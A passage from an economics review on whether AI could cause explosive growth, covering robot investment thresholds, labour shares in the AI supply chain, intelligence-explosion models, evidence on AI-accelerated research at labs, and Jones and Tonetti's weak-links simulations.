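where A is now the output of a robot per year relative to its cost, and BL is effective labour. The previous discussion of this model concerned wages, but it also shows how suddenly such a sector could appear.

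Investors choose between robots and equipment for workers. If α is one third and the equipment is worth three years of output, equipment earns a third of a third, or 11% a year. As long as a robot produces less than 11% of its cost a year, nobody builds any, and the robot sector has a size of exactly zero. Once robots do better than that, investors move capital into them until equipment earns A as well. This happens when

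equipment = (α/A)^(1/(1−α)) × BL

This formula does not include total capital, so equipment grows only as fast as effective labour, and all other new capital goes into robots.

Suppose A jumps to 15%. The formula implies that equipment should shrink by 36%. Existing equipment, such as a delivery van, can't be turned into robots, but it wears out at 5% a year, so the adjustment takes about nine years if investors stop replacing it. Robots would dominate new investment throughout that time. Moving that much capital into robots would raise output by only about 2%, because when A is 15%, robots are only slightly better than the equipment they replace.

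Robots can therefore take over investment without causing explosive growth. If people save 25% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, robots can sustain growth of 0.25 × A − 5% a year from their own output. If effective labour grows by 2% a year, robots raise long-run growth above 2% only if A is above 28%. If A is between 11% and 28%, new capital goes into robots for a while, but growth eventually returns to 2%. If A is 40%, growth settles at 5%. Growth keeps accelerating only if A keeps improving.

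This makes the size of the robot sector a poor warning sign, because it is zero whether A is 1% or 10.9%. Comparing a robot's yearly output with its cost would show much better how close the switch is.

### How much labour the AI supply chain uses

*Explosive growth from substitution* proposes measuring the labour share of the entire AI supply chain to check whether machines are close to reproducing without people. The chain includes chip-making tools, chip design and fabrication, data centre construction, electricity generation and the applications that run on the chips.

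The proposal draws on research by Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson on the Industrial Revolution. Britain's population, wages and capital stock all grew quickly from 1750. If the economy had still depended on land as much as before, land would have become scarce and rents would have soared. But rents stayed nearly flat, which suggests that land had become less important, probably because coal and steam power replaced energy from crops, wood and animals. If AI similarly made production less dependent on labour, labour's share of the supply chain would fall.

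It would not have to reach zero to matter. Suppose labour receives a fraction ℓ of income along the whole chain, the workforce is constant, and the elasticity between labour and capital is one. Machines then grow at the rate of technical progress plus (1 − ℓ) times their own growth rate, which works out as

growth of machines = technical progress / ℓ

With progress of 1% a year, machines grow by 1.6% a year if labour's share ℓ is 62%, by 10% if ℓ is 10%, and by 20% if ℓ is 5%. But if labour and capital are complements in machine-making, labour's share rises as machines accumulate, and growth slows again. A low labour share today would therefore be encouraging, but it wouldn't prove that fast growth will last.

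US data suggest that labour's share is still high. According to *Computer and Electronic Products*, a series from the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, labour received 49.8% of the value of the industry's production in 2024, capital received 30.3%, and suppliers received the rest. Labour therefore received 62% of the income that stayed in the industry, down from 71% in 1987 but up from 53% in 2010.

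Chip-making looks more automated. In *Labor Share for Manufacturing*, another Bureau of Labor Statistics series, labour's share of costs in the semiconductor and component industry fell from 36.5% in 1987 to 18.1% in 2011, then rose to 32.9% in 2023. Makers of electrical equipment and appliances spent 27.4% of the value of their production on labour in 2024, according to the Bureau's *Electrical Equipment, Appliances, and Components*. But these figures leave out suppliers' workers. If a chip-maker spends 33% of its revenue on its own workers and 40% on supplies, and labour receives 60% of what the suppliers earn, the full labour share is 57%.

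Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows each dollar of spending down the supply chain and calculates what share of it ends up paying for capital. A share of 100% would mean complete self-replication. In July 2026, the share for electronics was flat or falling slightly, and the highest share for any sector was flat and below its peak earlier this century. Trammell and Korinek also report little sign of a growth explosion in the supply chains for robots and computers, but this is not independent confirmation because Trammell also works on the Stanford project.

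That is good evidence that electronics as a whole is not approaching self-replication. It is weaker evidence about AI, because electronics also includes products such as medical and measuring instruments, and much of the world's advanced chip fabrication is done outside the United States. Labour's growing share of the US industry may even reflect firms keeping design at home while moving automated fabrication abroad. *Explosive growth from substitution* identifies no serious estimate for the AI supply chain itself, and recommends that different researchers each study one link.

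Economy-wide figures can't replace such an estimate. Bontadini and colleagues point out that AI can replace labour both in the industry that makes AI and in the industries that use it. Either raises capital's share of national income, so that share alone doesn't show where labour was replaced. Self-replication depends on the industry that makes AI, while broad productivity gains depend mainly on the industries that use it. An AI developer that automated all of its programming would have automated only part of self-replication, because it would still depend on people to build chip factories and power stations.

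We also could not use a labour share near zero to work out how fast machines could multiply. *The AI Industrial Explosion* treats this as a question about physical production and calculates how quickly capital could reproduce itself once machines do all the work. It uses government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other.

### Land, energy and minerals

A supply chain without workers still needs sites, electricity and metals. If these are in fixed supply and the elasticity between them and everything else is one, they limit growth in the same way as labour did in the formula above:

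growth of output = technical progress / share of the fixed inputs

The usual reply to the objection about resources is that this share is small. In Trammell and Korinek's land example, a share of 5% still allowed growth of 20% a year.

The answer depends heavily on that 5% share. If it were 10%, the same progress would support growth of 10%, and if it were 20%, only 5%. The 5% is also an average for the whole economy. For self-replicating machines, the share in the machine-making chain is what matters, and it may be higher because data centres use a lot of electricity. Land that only consumer industries need limits growth much less because, as in Rebelo's model, the core can keep growing without it.

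Resources would be a harder constraint if they were gross complements to everything else. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a starting resource share of 5%, output could rise at most 20-fold without better resource technology, and with an elasticity of 0.3 only 3.6-fold. The rising resource share would make the constraint visible long before it stopped growth. With an elasticity of 0.5, the share rises in proportion to output, so it would be 10% once output had doubled and 50% once output had risen tenfold.

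Trammell and Korinek cite studies in which the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs is far below one over short periods but much higher over long ones. They infer that the resource share has stayed low because people kept finding ways to use resources more efficiently. This weakens the reply that resources are only 5% of the economy. Such progress kept the share low while the economy grew by a few per cent a year, but it might not keep up with growth of 20%. In that case, growth would eventually fall to the rate at which resource technology improves. Trammell and Korinek still expect a long period of acceleration first, because resources would not slow growth much until their share was much higher.

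They regard minerals as less of a problem than energy. Rare-earth metals, which electronics needs, exist in low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so people can keep extracting them given enough energy. Under explosive growth, though, energy use would soon match even the supply of sunlight. If energy use grew by 2% a year, it would take about 430 years to match the sunlight that reaches the Earth, but at 20% a year it would take only 47.

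## When only AI research is automated

One claim is that AI only has to replace people in research on software and chips to cause an economic singularity. This is less demanding than building self-replicating machines, which would need chip factories and power stations that run without workers. A better algorithm can run on all existing chips at once, whereas robots have to be built for every workplace. If AI systems do the research that improves AI, each improvement also enlarges the research workforce, so automating a small number of jobs might be enough.

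People usually call the result an intelligence explosion. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the term to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design even better machines. An intelligence explosion is an acceleration in what AI systems can do, not necessarily in economic output.

The related term "recursive self-improvement" is less precise. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth superexponential, or for AI development without people. Any lab whose programmers use AI already has some feedback, so the important question is how strong it is.

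### Diminishing returns to research

Researchers can find each idea only once, and the easy ones tend to come first. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of removing duplicated text from the data that language models learn from. Growth models usually represent this as

growth of technology = δ × R^λ / A^β

where R is research effort, A is the level of technology and δ is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most one, is lower when researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers stays constant, growth slows as A rises. Steady growth requires R^λ to rise as fast as A^β, which means

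growth of technology = r × growth of research effort, where r = λ/β

The number r measures the returns to research. If r is one, each doubling of technology takes a doubling of research effort.

Suppose AI does all software research, and doubling software quality lets the same chips do twice as much research. Research effort then rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). This is the earlier blow-up equation with v = λ − β. Software quality reaches infinity at a finite date if r is above one, grows at a constant rate if r is exactly one, and grows at a falling rate if r is below one.

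Published estimates of r for software fall on both sides of one. The central estimates Tadepalli collects range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models, and the interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21.

### The explosion condition

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) connects AI research to the rest of the economy through two feedback loops. In the technological loop, better software speeds up chip research, and better chips can run more AI researchers, who improve both software and chips. In the economic loop, research raises output, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes superexponential if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

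A simplified version with two fields, software (S) and hardware (H), shows how this works. Let f be the share of a field's research tasks that AI does, and assume an elasticity of one between those tasks and the tasks people do. Growth accelerates if

(f_S × r_S) + (f_H × r_H) + e > 1

Each term is the percentage by which AI labour eventually grows in response to 1% more AI labour. In software, that 1% raises research effort by f_S%, which eventually improves software by f_S × r_S%. Better software increases AI labour because each chip gets more done. The hardware term works the same way. The term e covers the rest of the economy, where AI raises output and part of the extra output is spent on more chips. If the terms add up to more than one, 1% more AI labour leads to more than 1% of further AI labour, and growth accelerates.

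The thresholds that Davidson and colleagues report are consistent with returns of about 1 in software and 5 in hardware.

| Where AI does some of the work | Share of tasks needed for explosive growth | In the simplified version |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors | 13% | 1/(1 + 5 + 1.7) |
| Software and hardware research | 17% | 1/(1 + 5) |
| Hardware research only | 20% | 1/5 |
| Software research only | On the edge even at 100% | 1/1 |

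The 1.7 in the top row is the contribution of the rest of the economy that a 13% threshold implies.

Hardware accounts for most of this result. Automating software research as well lowers the threshold only from 20% to 17%. A new chip design has to go through a factory before it adds any AI labour. The condition shows whether growth eventually accelerates, not how long that takes.

The more serious problem is that the baseline assumes an elasticity of one, which removes bottlenecks. If AI does 17% of research tasks and AI labour grows a millionfold, research effort rises about tenfold, even though people still do the other 83% of tasks at their old pace. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited AI labour could raise research effort by at most 45%, even if people moved from the automated tasks to the others. The low thresholds therefore describe an economy without bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues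 also analyse bottlenecks and find that growth can still explode if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

### The six-year simulation

Davidson and colleagues also simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The simulated economy reaches a singularity within six years when the model is calibrated to trends in AI progress.

In the simplified condition, software contributes 1, hardware contributes 0.25 (5 × 0.05), and the rest of the economy contributes about 0.08, for a total of about 1.33. Automating software research alone would produce steady growth, and automating 5% of tasks elsewhere makes growth accelerate. The total stays above one unless returns in software are below about two thirds, which is lower than any of the central estimates above. So the prediction of accelerating growth doesn't depend on an optimistic figure for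 software, although the six-year date might. The prediction does depend on the elasticity, since automating 5% of tasks makes little difference if the other 95% are bottlenecks.

The six years also start only once AI does all software research, which is not yet the case.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If the supply of chips is fixed, they might have to wait for experiments to run as their number grows. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between research computing and research labour.

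- If the elasticity is above one, software quality explodes when r is above one.
- If it is exactly one, r has to exceed 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of computing in research. If γ is one half, r has to exceed 2, which is more than any of the central estimates above.
- If it is below one, the fixed supply of computing puts a ceiling on research effort. An explosion then requires ideas to get easier to find over time. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since human researchers could then cause an explosion without any help from AI.

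Whitfill and Wu estimate the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the labs used much more of it per employee, which gives an elasticity of 2.58. But useful experiments may have to be almost as large as the latest models, which grew so quickly that the cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu use the number of large experiments as the input instead of the amount of computing, they estimate an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

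The same data therefore support both easy substitution and none at all. Neither figure deserves much weight, because there are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing. They assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of large experiments a lab could run therefore never changes in their data, so the data can't show how labs respond when it does. They acknowledge that the low estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

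### Tasks that still need people

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of bottlenecks. Tadepalli's model of AI research shows how these interact. If AI does a share α of tasks and the task elasticity σ is below one, then even unlimited AI labour can raise research effort to at most

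(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what people would achieve alone. If AI does half of the tasks, the maximum is 2 when the elasticity is zero and 5.9 when it is 0.61, Tadepalli's baseline. If AI does 90%, the maximum is 10 or 366.

Tadepalli concludes that an intelligence explosion with a fixed amount of computing requires fast progress on two measures. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do eventually hold back research, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks. Each measure has its own returns ratio, and the lower of the two determines whether progress accelerates.

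The ratio for efficiency is 1.07, because the computing needed for a given level of performance falls by 0.92 log points a year (about 2.5-fold) while the research workforce grows by 0.86 (about 2.4-fold). But one of the estimates behind the 0.92 is only 0.09, because it excludes improvements that work only at large scale. Using that estimate alone would give a ratio of about 0.1. This is a serious objection to the 1.07 figure, since a lab with fixed computing could not keep scaling up its models.

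Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI model completes half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli infers that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. Tadepalli then counts only the part of this progress that comes from better software and gets a returns ratio of 3.45.

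That figure seems less reliable than its distance from one suggests. At the recent pace, a year of progress would automate 92% of the research work that only people can do, which should be very noticeable inside an AI lab. METR's test tasks also have clear goals, while much of research is deciding what the goal should be.

When Tadepalli draws the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both ratios exceed one in 49% of draws, and the efficiency ratio is the lower of the two in 80%. Tadepalli stresses that the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The model leaves out the need for computing power to run experiments, which could prevent an explosion even if both ratios exceed one. It also leaves out AI systems with better research judgement than any person, which could make an explosion more likely.

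### Limits on working in parallel

Even if AI could do every research task, a million AI researchers might not be much faster than a thousand. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026) gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to develop and test improvements in several rounds.

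In the usual equation, the exponent λ makes extra researchers less useful, but R^λ still rises without limit, so enough researchers could produce any rate of progress. Trammell instead assumes that the technology available at any given time limits how much research effort people or machines can usefully combine. For example, some AI experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and AI researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work.

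This limit can rise as technology improves, for example through faster chips or better ways to coordinate AI agents. If it rises at least as fast as research effort, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than technology, an explosion still occurs, but more slowly. If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

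Trammell still expects automated research to cause a technological explosion, but thinks the timing can't be predicted from past returns to research. AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people because they can start with identical knowledge and share their work instantly, which could allow a large one-time jump in speed. Nobody has measured how quickly the limit rises after that. Trammell suggests giving teams of AI agents of different sizes the same research problem and comparing their progress over a fixed period.

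### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI, but that AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor without people. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic has also divided its model research into 378 task categories and rated how far AI has automated each one. It published only aggregate results, so outsiders can't tell from them which tasks remain to be automated.

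The available measures of productivity are hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Discussing this figure in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa calculates that coding agents alone plausibly make individual researchers more than twice as productive. Such a calculation depends on the elasticity of substitution between coding and other research work. If coding were a third of research and the elasticity were one, eight times as much code would double research output. With an elasticity of 0.5, output would rise by only 41%. The usefulness of the code may also have risen less than eightfold.

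Staff estimates of their own productivity gains range from about twofold to about fourfold. METR reports in a July 2026 note that the sources of both figures advise great caution. In an Anthropic survey, 4 of 18 respondents thought the company's Claude Mythos Preview model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the tools around it.

These figures make it likely that AI already does a substantial share of software research at leading labs. They don't show that the 17% threshold has been passed, because that threshold applies to chip research too.

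### Whether AI progress has sped up

The best evidence on the speed of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the speed-up is 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

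METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and is confident that faster growth in training computing doesn't explain it. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated speed-up falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other labs. Outsiders also can't fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

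A plausible rival explanation is that Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 was a gain OpenAI had already made from training models to reason at length. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's comment on METR's findings, notes that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced such models. Coding agents were then too weak to have caused that, and Anthropic's speed-up looks similar. In both cases the pace of progress was roughly steady before and after the change, whereas an intelligence explosion requires the pace to keep increasing.

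Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI has sped up research and considers this moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion. Progress roughly doubled in speed when labour began growing faster, even though computing did not. Davidson argues that this rules out the view that computing is already a strict bottleneck, though it could become one later. If computing accounts for 40% of research costs and the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour is 0.5, for example, six times as much labour would double research effort, but adding labour alone could never raise it more than 2.5-fold. A twofold speed-up is therefore compatible with a low elasticity and with research effort nearing its limit.

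OpenAI's models show a sharper change on a different measure. In pretraining, the first stage of training, language models learn to predict text. Their loss measures how badly they predict text they haven't seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of this loss and argued that progress in prediction is key to understanding advances in AI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the record for METR. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

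This need not be the result of AI doing research. Gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once. That would produce a rapid catch-up, which should fade once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas AI-driven research should keep the loss falling quickly. The next few models will help distinguish the two explanations.

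Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it excludes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad indexes of capability don't show the same break in trend. METR proposes that this is because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers. The loss record is strong evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved unusually fast in 2026, but weak evidence that a self-sustaining feedback loop caused it.

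METR's note on recursive self-improvement lists several things that could end an acceleration, including shortages of data and of computing power for experiments. It finds no overwhelming evidence for any of them, and does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Davidson expects that automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster, even if that progress did not keep accelerating.

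### From better AI to higher output

During an intelligence explosion, GDP could grow more slowly than AI capabilities. Suppose AI does 5% of the work in the rest of the economy, as in the six-year simulation, and the elasticity of substitution between AI and human tasks is one. If AI labour grew a millionfold, output would only double through this channel. AI labour would have to grow 38-fold each year to raise annual output growth to 20%.

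In a Type II explosion, AI labour eventually grows faster than that, so output passes the 20% threshold and then explodes too. This again depends on the elasticity. If it is 0.5 and the automated share stays at 5%, unlimited AI labour could raise output by at most 11%, even if displaced workers moved to other tasks. AI systems could then improve without bound while the economy barely grew, unless they also learned to do much more of the work outside AI research.

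## The argument that growth stays in a small part of the economy

AI could improve without bound while the economy barely grows, and some economists expect a mild version of this for decades. They accept that AI will get much better quickly, but argue that most production needs many different tasks, and that plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. In this application of the Baumol effect to tasks, the price of some tasks collapses as AI makes them abundant, and the economy then grows about as fast as people improve at the rest.

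Charles Jones, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), calls tasks "weak links" when the task elasticity is below one, because the scarcest task then limits total output, as the weakest link limits the strength of a chain. The economist Michael Kremer built a model on this idea in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

The strongest evidence for the argument is the history of computers. Jones points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times as productive. Computers calculate almost instantly, but a person still has to decide what to calculate. US income per person kept growing at about 2% a year throughout, so anyone who expects one fast-improving sector to cause a singularity has to explain why computers didn't.

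### Where the argument comes from

The argument took its present form in 2019, when Aghion and colleagues tried to repair an older model of automation by Joseph Zeira. In Zeira's model the task elasticity is exactly one, and income per person grows in the long run at

growth = technical progress / (1 − share of tasks that machines do)

With technical progress of 1.3% a year, raising machines' share of tasks from 35% to 50% would raise growth from 2% to 2.6% a year. Capital's share of income would also rise by 15 percentage points. Machines took over many tasks in the twentieth century, but for most of the century neither growth nor capital's share rose much.

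Aghion and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between tasks below one, so that adding machines lowers capital's share of income and can offset the increase from automation. In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. The automated share of tasks approaches 100%, but growth settles at a steady rate and capital still receives only about a third of income, because the few tasks left to people are essential and expensive.

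However, steady growth does not prove the weak-links explanation. Aghion and colleagues mention a rival one by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which people invent new tasks as quickly as machines take over old ones.

The argument also applies to superintelligence. Computers became more than 100 billion times faster between 1943 and 2016, while power stations became only modestly more efficient, because thermodynamics limits how much work an engine can get from heat. If output depends on both computing and power generation, such limits might hold back even an infinitely intelligent machine. Aghion and colleagues conclude that a growth explosion requires machines to do every task when the task elasticity is below one, but that a large enough fraction of tasks is sufficient when it is exactly one.

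### What infinite software would add

How much would output rise if AI made one group of tasks infinitely abundant? Let M be the output of those tasks and N the output of all others. Total output is

Y = (M^ρ + N^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and σ is the task elasticity. Under competition, the first group's share of spending, s, equals (M/Y)^ρ. The share of everything else is therefore

1 − s = (N/Y)^ρ

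Now let M go to infinity. Since σ is below one, ρ is negative, so M^ρ goes to zero and total output becomes N. The share equation tells us how large N is compared with the original output:

new output / old output = (1 − s)^(1/ρ) = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of US GDP. With an elasticity of 0.5 the exponent is −1, so infinite software multiplies output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%. In slides for a May 2026 talk, Jones (2026) concludes that infinite software would make Americans "just 2% richer". The table shows output as a multiple of its starting level for different shares and elasticities.

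| Share made infinitely abundant | Task elasticity 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| 33% | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 16 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 10,000 |

The conclusion about software is fairly safe, since even an elasticity of 0.8 gives a gain of only 8%. For larger shares of the economy, the gain depends almost entirely on the elasticity. If AI took over half of the economy within 20 years, output would grow by an extra 0.9% a year at an elasticity of 0.2, but by about 15% a year at 0.8.

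The middle rows are roughly what economists mean by AI that can do all cognitive work. Jones and Tonetti assume that this work earns half of labour's income, or a third of GDP, and use an elasticity of 0.3, which gives a gain of 19%. (Their draft prints 18%.) According to Conversable Economist, Jones's published essay also gives a gain of 19%, but for cognitive work making up 50% of inputs. The formula gives that result at an elasticity of 0.2, which *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) reports as the value in Jones and Tonetti's model. At 0.3 the gain would be 35%.

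The limit matters well before software becomes infinitely abundant. At an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold increase in software brings nine tenths of the possible gain. GDP would therefore be almost the same whether AI made software ten times or a billion times more abundant, unless AI also started doing other things.

The calculation keeps N fixed, which assumes that people whose work AI takes over produce nothing afterwards. If they and their equipment were just as useful in the remaining tasks, N would rise by a factor of 1/(1 − s). With a share of one third and an elasticity of 0.3, the total gain would then be 78% instead of 19%. That is an upper limit, because an accountant can't easily become an electrician, but the small figures do partly reflect the assumption about displaced workers. Either way, the gain is a one-time rise in output and not a singularity.

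### Computing's share of income

If computing were a gross substitute for other inputs, its share of income should have risen sharply as it became abundant. Instead, computers' share of US private-business income has fallen since 2000. Jones and Tonetti note that a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. The price of computing fell so far that firms now spend a smaller share of their income on it, even though they use much more.

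This is good evidence that the elasticity is below one, but poor evidence that it is as low as 0.3. If computing power grew by 30% a year relative to other inputs after 2000, or about 400-fold by 2023, and computers did not spread to any new tasks, the fall from 4.3% to 3.0% would imply an elasticity of about 0.94. Under the same assumptions, an elasticity of 0.3 would have reduced computers' share to almost zero.

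The two figures are compatible if computers kept spreading to new tasks, as they do in Jones and Tonetti's model, because this would have held up their share. But we can't tell from the income data alone whether the elasticity is low and the spread was fast, or the elasticity is close to one and the spread was slow. Starting from a 3% share, infinite computing would raise output by only 1.3% if the elasticity is 0.3, but by about 60% if it is 0.94.

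### How Jones and Tonetti measure automation

Jones and Tonetti try to separate the two by measuring how many tasks machines have taken over since 1950. The newest full version of their paper is from March 2026.

Their model has a fixed set of tasks, and technology brings new ways of doing them. Farmers have always tilled the soil, for example, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor guided by satellite. A firm gives a task to a machine once the machine can do it more cheaply than a worker. Productivity can rise because machines get better at their tasks, because people get better at theirs, or for other reasons, such as better products.

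Handing a task to a machine brings no gain at first, because firms switch when the machine and the worker cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have. For total factor productivity, this means

productivity growth = baseline + capital share × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

The baseline is the part of labour-augmenting productivity growth that comes from people improving and from everything else except automation. Nobody can observe it directly, so Jones and Tonetti subtract automation's contribution from the total, which is 2.3% a year in US private business. Automation contributes by concentrating the same workers on fewer tasks. If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year, this adds x/(1 − σ) to the growth rate. With x at 1.7% and σ at 0.3, automation adds 2.4 percentage points,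 so the baseline is about −0.1% a year.

Total productivity grew by 1.2% a year, so the second term must be about 1.3 percentage points. Dividing that by a capital share of 0.35 implies that machines improved more than 3.5 points a year faster than people. Jones and Tonetti report a gap of 3.6 points for all private business. Among the five industries they study, it ranges from 3.2 in agriculture to 9.5 in computers.

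These gaps are lower bounds if newly automated tasks use, on average, at least as much labour as the tasks people keep. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard, such as complex mathematics, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking. When tasks are complements, firms need a lot of labour for the tasks people do badly, and machines would take these first. The assumption is plausible, and future research could test it.

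Measuring x was harder, because no official statistics record which tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to search the literature but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. For each sector, the tool listed at least a hundred essential tasks that people could in principle do, then estimated how far firms had automated each one at roughly ten-year intervals. For private business, the average level of automation rises from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

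In a draft from January 2026, Jones and Tonetti called this step the key weak link in their results. If the true rate of automation were half of ChatGPT's estimate, the lower bound on the gap in private business would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. The finding that machines improve at least 3 points a year faster than people therefore depends on those estimates being roughly correct. Jones and Tonetti plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times. This would show how much the answers vary, but not whether they are right on average.

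### If automation had stopped in 1950

Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving at the same pace but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. They find that US private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023, or about 1.0 of the 1.2 percentage points a year.

Most of that growth disappears because machines would have become extremely good at a fixed list of jobs. As their work became abundant, capital's share of income would have fallen to almost zero, whereas it was actually 42% in 2023. Further improvements in machines would then have added almost nothing, because their contribution to growth is proportional to capital's share of income.

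| Sector | Automation stops in | Productivity growth lost, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 28% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1987 | 50% |
| Software | 1987 | 50% |
| Computers | 1987 | 20% |

The loss is smaller in most industries partly because automation stops there in 1987, which leaves less time for the effect to build up.

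This calculation assumes weak links by setting the elasticity at 0.3, so it doesn't test whether they exist. With an elasticity of 0.1, the loss in private business is at least 57%, and with 0.5 it is at least 134%, which would mean productivity would have fallen without further automation. If its assumptions are right, the calculation supports the view that machines raised output mainly by spreading to new tasks, and much less by getting better at the old ones. A forecast about AI would then depend far more on how many tasks AI can take over than on how well it does the ones it already has.

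### Two simulations of the future

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Research uses the same mix of machines and people as other production, so automation leads to more ideas, ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks. In the first simulation, machines keep improving as they have in private business since 1950. In the second, the whole economy has the computer industry's 9.5-point gap.

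Each simulation has three possible endings. Machines may eventually do every task, people may always keep 3% of tasks, or the human share may shrink towards zero without reaching it. Jones and Tonetti treat the last as their baseline.

| | Past patterns continue | The whole economy behaves like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of income per person at the start, in 2020 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
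| Growth later on | 2.5% by 2075 | Almost 10% by 2040 |
| Baseline ending | Growth climbs very slowly towards 19% a year | Infinite income around 2060 |
| Ending if people always keep 3% of tasks | Growth falls towards 0.5% a year | Growth falls towards 0.5% a year |

If past patterns continue, income in 2060 would be only 13% higher than with constant growth. The three endings, which include explosion and stagnation, would produce the same statistics for the next 75 years.

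The model therefore allows a singularity once machines have taken over the last weak links. Jones and Tonetti say so, and their argument is about how long that would take. In his slides, Jones says that growth could explode, but slowly. He also expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

Whether the baseline explodes depends on a number they call Φ, which measures how strongly automation and research feed each other. Growth explodes if Φ is above one. They show that it is approximately

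Φ = (improvement of people + x/(1 − σ)) / growth of output

If people improve by 0.5% a year, x is 1.7%, σ is 0.3 and output grows by 3%, then Φ is 0.98. The full calibration gives 0.95. For the computer industry, x is about 4% and Φ is about 2.

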